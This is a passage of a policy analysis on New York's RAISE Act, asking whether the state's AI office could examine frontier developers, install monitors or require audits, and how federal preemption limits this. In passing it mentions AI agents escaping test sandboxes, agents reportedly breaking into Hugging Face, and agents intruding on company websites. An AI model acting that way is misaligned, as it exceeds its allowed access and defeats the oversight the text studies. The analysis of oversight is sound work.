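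The wording of the RAISE Act also suggests that it does not extend the Department's ordinary powers to AI developers. It defines "superintendent" but uses the word only to say whom the office reports to. It gives the administrative powers to "the office", except the power to charge for costs, which it gives to the Department. It also spells out a hearing and a scale of fines for registration failures, which would have been largely unnecessary if the Department's ordinary powers already applied. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) reproduces a clause that preserves rights and remedies under existing law, so the Department keeps any powers it already had over a company but gains none from the clause.

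The Department could counter that its power to investigate misconduct covers any law the superintendent enforces, and that the office's fines make the RAISE Act one of those laws. A developer would reply that the fines concern only registration and that legislators left the safety framework to the Attorney General. No court has settled this, because the Act is not yet in force. If the Department won, it could subpoena developers it suspected of misconduct, but it would still have no right to examine a developer every year.

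The office probably does have subpoena power in its own hearings. Under section 304 of New York's State Administrative Procedure Act, the officer presiding over an agency hearing may issue subpoenas for witnesses and documents at the request of a party. This would help the office prove that a developer had concealed an owner, but not look for unknown problems, because the office needs a case before it can hold a hearing, and the documents must bear on that case. For example, a dispute about an undisclosed shareholder would be weak grounds for demanding a model's test results.

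Two provisions leave the office some room to ask for more. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so the office can add questions to the form. Section 1429 also lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements. The section's examples are providing follow-up information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office.

The form's questions may matter more than they first appear to, because the office can hold a hearing over false answers. Suppose the form asked which outside firms had tested the developer's models in the past year. If a developer named a firm that had done no testing, the office could subpoena the contract and fine the developer until it corrected the statement. A court might object if the office turned a form about identity and ownership into a long safety questionnaire. The office would learn only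 what the developer chose to write, even on a thorough form, unless someone had already given the office a reason to doubt an answer.

### The office in December 2026

Marc Gilman, the office's first full-time employee, is its deputy director for the RAISE Act. He was previously head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham's law school, according to Spangler. His background suits an office that will mostly check filings. He would also need scientists to judge whether a developer's biological-weapons tests were any good. In September WRFA reported that more full-time staff would join in the following weeks and months, and that the state's technology and homeland security agencies were also working on the Act.

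The state budgeted $10.4 million to implement the Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*, a Russian-language news report. The money was for computer systems as well as the team, and officials had not said how many people the office would eventually employ. The office could not pay for a review like Promontory's sanctions review for Standard Chartered, which was unusually large and cost more than five times this budget.

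The registration portal is the most complete part of the system. Companies must set up access, confirm that their users may act for them, and register by 1 January 2027. The state may take action against those that don't, but a spokesperson declined to tell The Paypers how. National Law Review's guide for developers cites Department guidance on registration and the quarterly deadline, but mentions no regulation made under section 1429. Guidance is quick to write and easy to correct, but the office will need a regulation to impose a new duty that it can enforce.

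#### The Attorney General's unit

Attorney General Letitia James has assigned enforcement of the Act to a new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. The unit is part of her office's Economic Justice Division and works with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It will also enforce laws on chatbots and synthetic advertising and give technical help to other investigations, which may leave it less time for frontier developers. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported that the unit was still hiring lawyers in late November.

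The unit has powers that the AI office lacks. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General investigate repeated or persistent illegality in business, issue subpoenas and ask a court for an injunction. An injunction against operating without a disclosure statement could worry a developer far more than a penalty of $1,000 a day. The Attorney General can also use laws on deceptive business practices and hacking. Legal 500 reports that a few states have sued, or are considering suing, over AI agents that intruded on other companies' websites. It also reports that states bringing AI cases have generally relied on consumer protection law.

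The Attorney General still has to learn that something is wrong before she can use these powers. In September her office urged AI workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity. A tip from an engineer who knows the company skipped a test could reveal more than a year of quarterly summaries would. But the state cannot base its supervision on tips, because a company whose employees say nothing may be well run or may have frightened or loyal staff.

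#### The Binghamton testing centre

The state's other source of technical help is the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. In January, the state university system announced a $30 million gift and $25 million of state money for it (SUNY, 2026). The plan was then mainly for research, and Hochul emphasised AI in "public sector applications" (EIN Presswire, *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*). By the time she launched the centre in November, alongside the portal, its role in oversight had become more direct. According to The Paypers, it would test advanced AI systems and work with the AI office to review developers' safety frameworks.

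Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reported that more than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private institutions. They will study whether AI systems can be manipulated or produce dangerous results, and the AI office badly needs that expertise. Greg Morrisett, a co-chair of the centre, told CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* that one problem was how to stop agents from escaping their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test them.

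But Engadget points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and that the RAISE Act does not provide access to unreleased models. Researchers could try to make a released model help with a cyberattack and compare the result with the developer's transparency report. That would test the safeguards customers encounter, but would reveal much less about what the model could do without them, because a refusal may hide a dangerous ability. To check a developer's claim that an unreleased model was below its danger threshold, the researchers would need access to that model and to the original tests, which the developer could decline to provide.

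## How the AI office could gain examination or monitorship powers

The AI office could probably use its existing rulemaking power to make developers send it many more documents. It would almost certainly need a new statute to inspect a developer's records and models, or to install a monitor against the developer's wishes. New York legislators have proposed two bills that would grant part of this authority. The other routes either require the developer's consent or cover only a small part of its business.

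### Examination by regulation

The Department has twice used a regulation to start examining an industry it had no specific statutory mandate to supervise. In 2015 its virtual-currency rule, 23 NYCRR 200, created the BitLicense and required licence holders to let the Department examine them at least once every two years. In 2018 it issued 23 NYCRR 201 after hackers stole data on more than 140 million people from the credit reporting agency Equifax. That rule required larger credit reporting agencies to register every year and accept examinations as often as the superintendent thought necessary.

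The 2018 rule added examination to a simple registration scheme, so it looks like a particularly good precedent, but the statute behind both rules was much broader than the RAISE Act.

| | The 2015 and 2018 rules | An examination rule for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Financial Services Law | RAISE Act, section 1429 |
| Who makes the rule | The superintendent | The AI office |
| What the rules may cover | Financial products and services | Implementation of the Act, including extra reports and publications |
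| Purpose of the statute | Sound and prudent financial firms, through regulation and supervision | Safety and transparency |
| Cost of refusing an examination | The firm may lose its licence or registration | None stated |

Examination is an ordinary part of supervising a financial firm, so the Department could present both rules as carrying out the Financial Services Law. It mainly had to show that a bitcoin exchange or a credit report involved a financial product or service. In 2022 legislators in effect accepted the virtual-currency system by letting the Department charge licence holders for its cost.

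Section 1429 of the bill has two sentences (New York State Senate, 2026). The first authorises the office to make rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The second lets it "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency.

The office would have to rely on the first sentence. The Act makes it responsible for implementing the whole article, which requires developers to follow their frameworks. The office could argue that it needs to inspect developers' test records because nobody can check compliance without them. The legislature's findings support this argument a little, because they describe incident reports as a way for the government to "monitor effectively".

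A developer would reply that the findings call for disclosures and do not mention inspection, and that the Act leaves breaches of a framework to the Attorney General. The New York State Senate's announcement of the December 2025 law did not list inspection among the new office's tasks. The wording of section 1429 also supports the developer. If its first sentence already allowed any rule that made the Act easier to enforce, legislators would have had little need to add the second sentence about reports.

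Even a valid examination rule would be hard to enforce, because neither the Attorney General nor the office can penalise a developer for refusing to admit an examiner. The office might try to add a consent to examination to the registration form, much as Coinbase signed a supervisory agreement when it received its licences. However, the Act lets the office use the form to ask for information, which does not include a promise to admit examiners.

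#### The test for agencies that overstep

A court would probably judge an examination rule by *Boreali v. Axelrod*, a 1987 decision of New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals. A statute allowed the state's Public Health Council to deal with any matters affecting public health, and the council used it to restrict smoking in many indoor public places. The court struck down the restrictions because the council had made policy decisions that belonged to the legislature. It gave four reasons, which later courts have used as a guide without requiring an agency to prevail on all four.

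The first was that the council had weighed health against other interests, for example by exempting bars and offering waivers for financial hardship. The AI office could avoid exemptions by examining every large frontier developer, a group the legislature has already defined. It would still have to decide how much expense and loss of secrecy developers should bear for safety. Hochul and the legislators bargained over that question and settled on published frameworks and summaries, so a court might conclude that the office was reopening the bargain.

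The council had also written its smoking code without guidance from legislators. The office has a good deal of guidance, and could describe examination as a way to check compliance with existing duties. However, the Act specifies even how many contacts a developer must name, so legislators are very unlikely to have meant the office to create a right of inspection by itself.

Third, the legislature had considered about forty smoking bills over the previous decade or so and failed to agree. The legislative history of AI inspection is much shorter, but developers could quote Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act and wrote in a memo for his later verification bill that "no mechanism exists to verify" whether companies follow their safety plans. One senator's remark about a later bill is weak evidence of what the whole legislature intended. The 2026 amendment is better evidence,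 because both chambers and the governor agreed to a text that dropped officials' access to unredacted protocols.

The last reason was that the council had not used any special expertise in health to write the code. The AI office could draw on relevant expertise, because the Department's examiners know how to inspect a company and the scientists at Binghamton could advise on which tests and records matter. A rule they wrote together would impress a court more than one copied from the BitLicense.

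An examination rule issued by the AI office would probably fail in court. The Department won a similar case in 2022, when the Court of Appeals upheld its rule that sellers of life insurance and annuities must act in the customer's best interest. But the Department already licensed those sellers and had wide authority over their conduct. The AI office does not license developers and lacks such authority over them.

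#### What a reporting rule could obtain

A rule that only required documents would be much safer, because section 1429 expressly lets the office ask for plans, protocols and frameworks.

If a developer's framework requires a test for biological-weapons knowledge before every release, the office could require the developer to file the test protocol, the scores and the name of the manager who accepted them. A skipped test would leave a gap in the filing, and a scientist could check whether the scores supported the release. If the developer filed nothing, the Attorney General could probably seek a penalty, because the filing would count as a document that the developer had to transmit under the Act.

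Developers would resist sending their unredacted frameworks. The Act lets them redact documents they publish, and the office could argue that a confidential filing is not a publication. Developers would answer that legislators considered giving officials this access but removed the provision. They would also worry about leaks. The Act's exemptions from the Freedom of Information Law do not expressly cover frameworks sent to the office, but the general exemption for trade secrets would probably protect the most sensitive parts.

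The office might go further and require a yearly report from an outside reviewer. That would look like a reporting requirement, but it would force developers to hire a reviewer, and it would closely match a bill that legislators have not passed. A court would therefore be more likely to reject it than a rule requiring developers to submit records they already have.

A regulator that relies only on documents can be misled. Promontory's staff left the rising Dubai figures out of their report, and Swedbank left the Baltic subsidiaries out of its search. A developer could make similar omissions, and the office would have no examiner at the company to notice them.

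### Legislation

#### The verification bill

S10373 (A11636 in the Assembly) is the bill most directly relevant to this problem. It would require each large frontier developer to hire a third-party verifier every year, as an auditor rather than a monitor, to assess whether the company had followed its framework.

Gounardes introduced the bill on 15 May 2026. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, which reproduces the text, lists the Senate version in the Committee on Internet and Technology with no co-sponsors. Jordan Wright's Assembly version is in the Committee on Science and Technology. Unpassed bills lapse when New York's two-year legislative session ends, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again in 2027.

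The verifier would answer four questions:

- Has the developer followed its framework, and where has it failed to?
- Where is the framework too vague for anyone to assess compliance properly?
- Do the developer's redactions meet the Act's requirements?
- Do the findings contradict anything the developer has told the public or the government about catastrophic risk?

The verifier could see everything the developer had filed with the office, the unredacted versions of its published documents, and any other material "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. A developer could argue at length about what that phrase covers, so the bill also directs the office to define the required level of access by regulation.

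The developer would keep the full report for at least five years and show an unredacted copy to the office or the Attorney General on request. The verifier would publish a summary within sixty days of finishing. The full report would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Law, which would settle in advance disputes like the one Scantling had with the Department over Standard Chartered's monitor.

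Developers could use unaccredited verifiers until the end of 2028, and the office would have until 1 July of that year to write the accreditation rules. If the bill became law in mid-2027, each developer could choose a verifier for its first review, and perhaps its second, without the state checking the firm's competence. During this period, neither the developer nor the verifier could have a financial stake in the other. The developer could never make the verifier's pay depend on the result.

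These safeguards would not have stopped Promontory, because a firm can want more of a client's business without having a stake in the client. The accreditation rules could deal with this better. The bill lets the office impose any requirements it reasonably needs to protect the verifiers' independence, such as a waiting period before their employees may work for a developer. The office could use the same power to adopt the Deloitte code of conduct, which requires records of who commented on drafts and which recommendations the company rejected.

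Accreditation would also give the office a useful threat, because from 2029 a firm that lost it could no longer do this work for any large frontier developer. The Department used a comparable threat against Promontory.

The office would gain much less power over the developers themselves. It could read a verifier's report but would gain no right to read the records behind it, question the staff or repeat a test. If a developer denied its verifier access, only the Attorney General could seek a penalty. The bill also does not require the verifier to meet the office in private, although the office could probably make this a condition of accreditation.

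Gounardes's memo compares verification to a financial audit. Financial auditors apply accounting standards that the company did not write, whereas these verifiers would apply the developer's own framework. A second Gounardes bill would address this by having the state set minimum standards for frameworks, according to World Journal's Chinese-language report *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」*. That bill was also in committee in September.

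#### RAISE Act 2.0

Gounardes and Wright proposed a more ambitious bill, S10731, at the end of October. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* that the bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, would require independent, state-licensed "frontier examiners" to evaluate each company's safety practices and risk assessments. PYMNTS describes the requirement as an annual outside audit, although the name suggests bank examiners. A state licence would make the examiners more accountable to New York. They would be much closer to the Department's monitors if the office, rather than the developer, chose them.

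The bill would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, including well-funded companies that fall below the current revenue threshold because they have not yet sold anything. Developers would have to report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and report within 72 hours any significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research. A senior officer would have to certify their filings.

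The penalties would resemble those for banks. A first violation could cost up to $1 million a day and a later one up to $3 million a day, so a repeat violation lasting thirty days could cost up to $90 million. The AI office could also limit the computing power a developer used for training or automated research, if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a model's deployment in New York.

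A limit on computing power would give the office the kind of leverage the Department had over Standard Chartered's dollar clearing. A developer facing a limit might well offer to accept a monitor instead. The limit would be the hardest part of the bill to administer, because before imposing it the office would need to know what a training run was for and how dangerous the result might be. Wrongly stopping a run could delay the developer by months.

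Ben Snyder, who directs state policy at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fox-Sowell that examiners need the same technical background as a company's researchers, or the company could run "circles around them". The concern also applies to the verification bill, S10373, because a firm with excellent compliance lawyers could confirm that a developer had run a test without noticing that the test was too easy. The bill asks accredited verifiers to have both technical and compliance expertise.

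#### Audit laws elsewhere

The Paypers reported that Illinois's SB 315 adds compulsory audits to requirements similar to New York's, and that the audits begin on the same day as the RAISE Act. If developers already have to pay for an audit in Illinois, the extra cost of verification in New York may be modest, and New York could save itself some work by accepting the same report. But both states would then depend on the same reviewer, so a mistake by that firm could go unnoticed in both.

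California legislators have tried two other approaches. One was SB 813, a 2025 bill that proposed state-approved private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have had some protection if someone sued over harm from their models. This would give developers a reason to seek review without the threat of fines. But they might choose the most lenient reviewer, and a poor inspection would then weaken the claims of people injured by the model.

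AB 1405, from the same year, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol in a state register and giving people a way to report auditors' misconduct. New York's accreditation plan is stricter, since the office would judge a verifier's expertise and conflicts of interest before letting it work. A public complaints channel would still help, because a verifier's own employees are the people most likely to know that it has softened a report.

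The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A state that gave its officials a bank examiner's rights would go well beyond those laws.

#### What an examination clause would need

The Banking Law is a reasonable starting point for an examination clause, but legislators would need to do more than replace "bank" with "developer". Bank examiners mostly need access to books and staff, whereas AI examiners would also need to run tests on a model that might be dangerous or worth billions of dollars.

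| | Banking Law | AI clause |
|---|---|---|
| **Right to examine** | Whenever the superintendent thinks it necessary or advisable, and normally at least once a year | The same right over large frontier developers, with no need for suspicion |
| **What examiners see** | Books, finances, policies and compliance | Full test results, unreleased models, incident logs and records of release decisions |
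| **Location** | For foreign banks, New York offices and records in the state | Access to staff and systems outside New York, in person or remotely |
| **Refusal** | A penalty for each day | A daily penalty large enough to matter to the developer |
| **Secrecy** | Confidential examination reports | The same, with security rules for model weights and dangerous findings |
| **Repairs** | Orders to stop unsafe practices | Orders to correct a breach of the framework |
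| **Monitor** | No express power | An express power, with rules on selection, access, fees and length |
| **Final sanction** | Suspension or loss of the licence after a hearing, or a short suspension without one | Suspension of the right to operate a frontier model in New York |

The clause on monitors should not copy the Coinbase order too closely, because Coinbase agreed to a monitorship with no fixed limit, whereas a statute would impose monitorships on developers. Legislators could require the office to state the failures that justified a monitor, set a term of perhaps two years, and let the developer ask a court to review an extension. They could also have the office choose the monitor and collect the fees, for the reasons that the Deloitte, PwC and Promontory cases suggest.

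The Act's existing charge on developers could probably pay for examiners, but finding them would be harder. Adding a clause that lets the office hire outside specialists, bound by the same confidentiality duties as its staff, would be more realistic than waiting for the state to recruit a full team of AI researchers.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, released on 1 October as a framework but not yet introduced as a bill, models AI licensing on the oversight of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), companies worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Charters would have to be reapproved every ten years. A regulator would have strong leverage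 to negotiate for monitors if a company needed its permission to exist, but a state could get much of that leverage from a power to suspend registration.

#### Prospects in 2027

Hochul has shown some interest in a stronger law. When she announced the AI office's first full-time hire in September, reporters asked whether she regretted weakening the RAISE Act. World Journal reported that she did not answer directly but said there was room to strengthen the law and that the state could act in the next session. Alex Bores, the Act's sponsor in the Assembly, wanted to get more data from companies and consider wider monitoring and safety testing.

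Two months later Hochul said AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). A reporter interviewed in *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (Willard 2026) said she had moved from championing AI to being more of a sceptic, particularly in the closing months of her re-election campaign. That week she signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots.

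Hochul has also tended to choose milder measures than legislators wanted. She vetoed another AI bill before signing the toy ban, and her pause on new data centres was weaker than the one the legislature passed. She also insisted on a milder RAISE Act. Legislators last overrode a governor's veto in 2006, so she can probably insist on changes again. The study she proposed in September, on whether AI systems need an emergency "kill switch", would not require examiners.

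Annual verification therefore seems the most likely of these reforms to pass. It costs the state little, and at least one developer accepts part of the principle. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that Anthropic has proposed a federal bill with independent evaluators under the Commerce Department. It adds that AI companies might pay the evaluators' salaries, which would create a conflict of interest. The bill would let the government halt a model only over an imminent risk, and only through the federal courts in Washington. A company may thus support outside evaluation while opposing the powers a regulator would need to act on its findings.

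### Settlement

The office could ask for a monitor when it settled a case, even without new legislation. Under New York's State Administrative Procedure Act, an agency may normally end a hearing by agreement or consent order. If a developer failed to file its disclosure statement or put false information in it, the office could begin a proceeding under section 1428 of the RAISE Act and offer to settle.

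The Coinbase memorandum of 2022 is the obvious precedent, but Coinbase needed two licences from the Department. A developer in a section 1428 case would mainly face a fine of $1,000 a day, which it could stop by filing a correct statement. If a monitor cost $2 million, the developer could pay the fine for almost five and a half years with the same money and avoid having an outsider review its safety tests.

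The monitor would also be a poor fit for the offence. A false ownership list might justify an outside review of the developer's corporate records, but it has little to do with whether a model can help make a weapon. The office would have a better case if the developer had lied on the form about its safety testing, assuming the office had asked about it. Even then, the office would have to persuade the developer to accept a remedy far more expensive than the penalty.

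A settlement would need its own enforcement terms because the RAISE Act, unlike the Banking Law, sets no penalties for breaching a written agreement. The office would have to include agreed payments that the developer would owe if it refused the monitor access, or else sue for breach of contract.

A developer might accept all this to limit bad publicity or reassure investors before a sale of shares. The monitor would then probably examine only what the developer was willing to show. The Attorney General could instead use another law, such as the one that lets her sue businesses for repeated or persistent illegality, to ask a court for a monitor who would also report to the AI office.

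### Financial licences held by developers' affiliates

The Department already supervises some affiliates of AI developers. Google Payment Corp. and Amazon Payments have held New York money transmitter licences. Google is a leading developer of frontier models. Amazon develops the Nova models, but the RAISE Act applies to Amazon only if one of them passes the computing threshold. Meta and X also own payments companies, but these do not necessarily hold New York licences.

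Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is publicly known to have a comparable payments subsidiary. This alone makes the route unattractive as a general policy, since the Department would examine Google more closely than its main rivals because of a business unrelated to frontier safety.

The Department's rule for virtual-currency firms lets examiners look beyond the licence holder. A firm must help the superintendent examine an affiliate when this is necessary or advisable to determine the firm's own financial condition, soundness or compliance with the law. That purpose limits what examiners can ask. Suppose an AI developer owned a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied the model that screened the exchange's customers. Examiners could reasonably ask how the developer had tested the model for that task and who could change it, but they would have no good reason to ask what the model knows about viruses.

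The Paxos case is the nearest precedent for reaching a larger company through a licensed one. The Department put pressure on Binance's business in New York by stopping Paxos's token, but it could do this because it regulated the token.

The Department could apply blunter pressure by threatening to take away a payments company's licence unless the developer that owns it accepted an AI monitor. A court would probably ask what the developer's safety tests had to do with the payments company's fitness to hold a licence, and the Department would struggle to answer. The developer might also prefer to close or sell a small payments business.

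A less direct method is to ask banks and insurers about the AI they buy. The Department's cybersecurity regulation requires covered firms to assess the security of their outside technology suppliers. A bank that used OpenAI's models might therefore have to explain how it checked OpenAI's safeguards for customer data. The Department might learn something from the answers about how developers work, but a bank can obtain only what its supplier agrees to provide.

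### Voluntary agreements

Developers can give the office access without a new law, and two promises made in September 2026 give it an opportunity to seek that access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

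An embedded evaluator, like a monitor, could see more than someone who only reads quarterly summaries. Someone who works in the building can ask an engineer why a test changed, or notice that the safety team has stopped attending release meetings. But a company that invites an evaluator can decide what the evaluator sees and when the arrangement ends, whereas a monitor reports to a regulator that can punish the company for obstruction.

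Such access can be narrow. Snyder told Fox-Sowell that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the outside researchers who investigated had limited access to company information and only a few days for their review. In a letter to the Senate that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked Congress to require independent audits.

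In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the federal AI Safety Institute test major new models before and after release. New York could seek a similar agreement for the Binghamton researchers, who otherwise have to work with what companies disclose. A developer would have some reason to agree if the alternative was a harsher bill, but the state would have little leverage once that threat had passed.

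The RAISE Act can also make some of these promises enforceable. Each large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must then comply with the framework. If Anthropic committed in its framework to having an embedded evaluator review every new model before release, and then released one without that review, the Attorney General could seek a penalty. A company that left the evaluator out of its framework could still face a penalty for materially false or misleading statements about the arrangement.

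The office could build on this with a reporting rule under which each developer files its evaluator's contract, including the limits on access, and any report that the evaluator or the White House accord's auditor produced. The rule would require only copies of existing documents, with no visits or new reviewers. Developers might respond by asking their auditors to deliver unfavorable findings orally, so the office would need to require a written report with minimum contents. That would bring it closer to the disputed step of requiring audits by regulation.

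A developer could still withdraw the promise by revising its framework, but it would have to publish the change, so the office would at least learn that the evaluator was leaving.

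## Federal and constitutional limits on state examination of AI developers

Even if New York gave the AI office full examination powers, developers could challenge those powers in federal court or ask Congress to override them. Congress is the greater threat because it could pass a statute barring state examiners outright, which President Trump's executive order against state AI laws cannot do by itself. The constitutional rules on searches and speech would mostly change how the office used its powers.

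### What an executive order can displace

Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. So does a regulation that a federal agency makes within the powers Congress gave it. An executive order is mainly an instruction to federal officials, and it can preempt state law only if Congress or the Constitution gives the president that authority. Congress has not authorised the president to set aside state AI laws.

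The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an order of 11 December 2025, directed the US Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and deny those states some federal broadband money. New York could keep its law even if it lost that money, and it could argue in court that Congress never attached such a condition to the grants.

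The instruction closest to the RAISE Act requires the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. A valid standard could displace New York's reporting duties. But the commission regulates communications by wire and radio, and it would have to persuade a court that this authority covers an AI developer's safety tests.

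The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers. In July 2026 the commission sought comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state laws this way. Either way, the theory would hardly affect examiners, because an inspection does not make a model change its answers.

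The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported that its memo gave three grounds for challenging a state law: that it is illegal, that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that existing federal regulations override it. Creating the task force did not change any developer's duties, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) points out, and the task force would have to win in court to change them.

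A lawsuit against a state AI law can have an effect without winning. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement on 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued and before any ruling. The state had already postponed the original law, so the suit may not have been decisive, but New York's legislators could face similar legal pressure.

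The Justice Department's claim against Colorado would be of little use against New York. The claim rested on equal protection, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), and the RAISE Act does not deal with discrimination. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year's preemption efforts mentions no suit against the RAISE Act, and in late November Crowell & Moring still expected the Act to take effect on time.

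xAI's argument about interstate commerce would be easier to reuse. Courts read the Constitution as limiting the burdens a state may place on trade with other states, even when Congress has not acted. xAI objected that Colorado was regulating conduct outside its borders. However, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. New York could similarly set conditions for models that companies offer in the state, as long as it treated local and outside developers alike.

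New York would have a weaker legal case for inspecting a model that a company trained and used only in California. The office could argue that the same tests determine whether a later release in New York is safe, or that an escaped model could harm New Yorkers wherever it escaped from. A court would probably accept the first argument more readily. An examination clause should therefore limit the office's access to models that the developer offers or plans to offer in New York.

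### The bills before Congress

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have stopped New York from adding examiners. Section 9 (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) forbids states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside assessment or incident reporting. Outside assessment means assessment by anyone except the developer, so the ban covers state examiners as well as private auditors. It also covers any duty to provide model weights, source code or test results for an assessment.

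The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the RAISE Act among the laws the clause targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers duties that states imposed before the bill became law, but New York could not use that doubt to defend an examination power it enacted afterwards.

In return, the federal bill would let New York's Attorney General opt in to receive reports and sue for up to $1 million per violation per day, much more than the RAISE Act allows. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a federally licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, not just whether it had followed its own framework. A Commerce Department official could order extra assessments,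 for example after an incident. These powers are closer to a bank monitor's than anything in the RAISE Act is, so a developer might face closer review under the federal bill even if New York lost its own role.

After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan's outline of 19 November replaced the ban with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet out.

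| Proposal | Which state laws it would override | Likely effect on a New York examination power |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Those that conflict with the federal law | Survives unless it conflicts |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Those aimed at AI development, for three years | Blocked for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting | Blocked |
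| FRONTIER Act, outline of November 2026 | Those less protective than the federal law | Probably survives |

Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026) describes the first two proposals. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for rules on frontier models but predicts that divided government will make the outcome uncertain. A broad ban on state AI laws looks unlikely, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on them.

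Supporters of federal preemption reasonably argue that state examinations would duplicate one another. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel in December that companies need a consistent standard across all fifty states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Having fifty teams examine the same model would be expensive and would increase the risk of a leak. States could avoid most of this by sharing one examination. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator on the same panel, opposed broad preemption but would leave to the federal government catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks the RAISE Act covers.

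Floor preemption, which lets states exceed a federal minimum, would still leave room for dispute. New York could argue that a state examiner adds protection to whatever a federal verifier provides. A developer could reply that every additional person with access to its weights makes theft more likely, so the state law is less protective. Congress would need to specify who decides whether a state law is more protective than the federal one.

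### What states keep when a federal regulator takes over

Banking law shows which powers New York might keep if Congress created a federal supervisor for AI developers. The National Bank Act largely reserves to federal officials the "visitorial powers" over federally chartered national banks, including the right to inspect their books. In 2005 New York's Attorney General, Eliot Spitzer, asked several national banks for lending data to see whether they discriminated by race. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, sued to stop him, as did a group of banks.

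In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a state may sue a national bank to enforce a valid state law and may then obtain evidence through the court. But the state may not supervise the bank or demand its records by issuing its own subpoenas outside a lawsuit.

A similar rule for AI would let New York's Attorney General sue a developer for breaking its framework. It would also take away her power to subpoena the developer before suing. To begin a case, she would need enough evidence from public documents, customers or employees. No such rule applies now, because no federal statute reserves the supervision of AI developers for federal officials.

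### How Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ left

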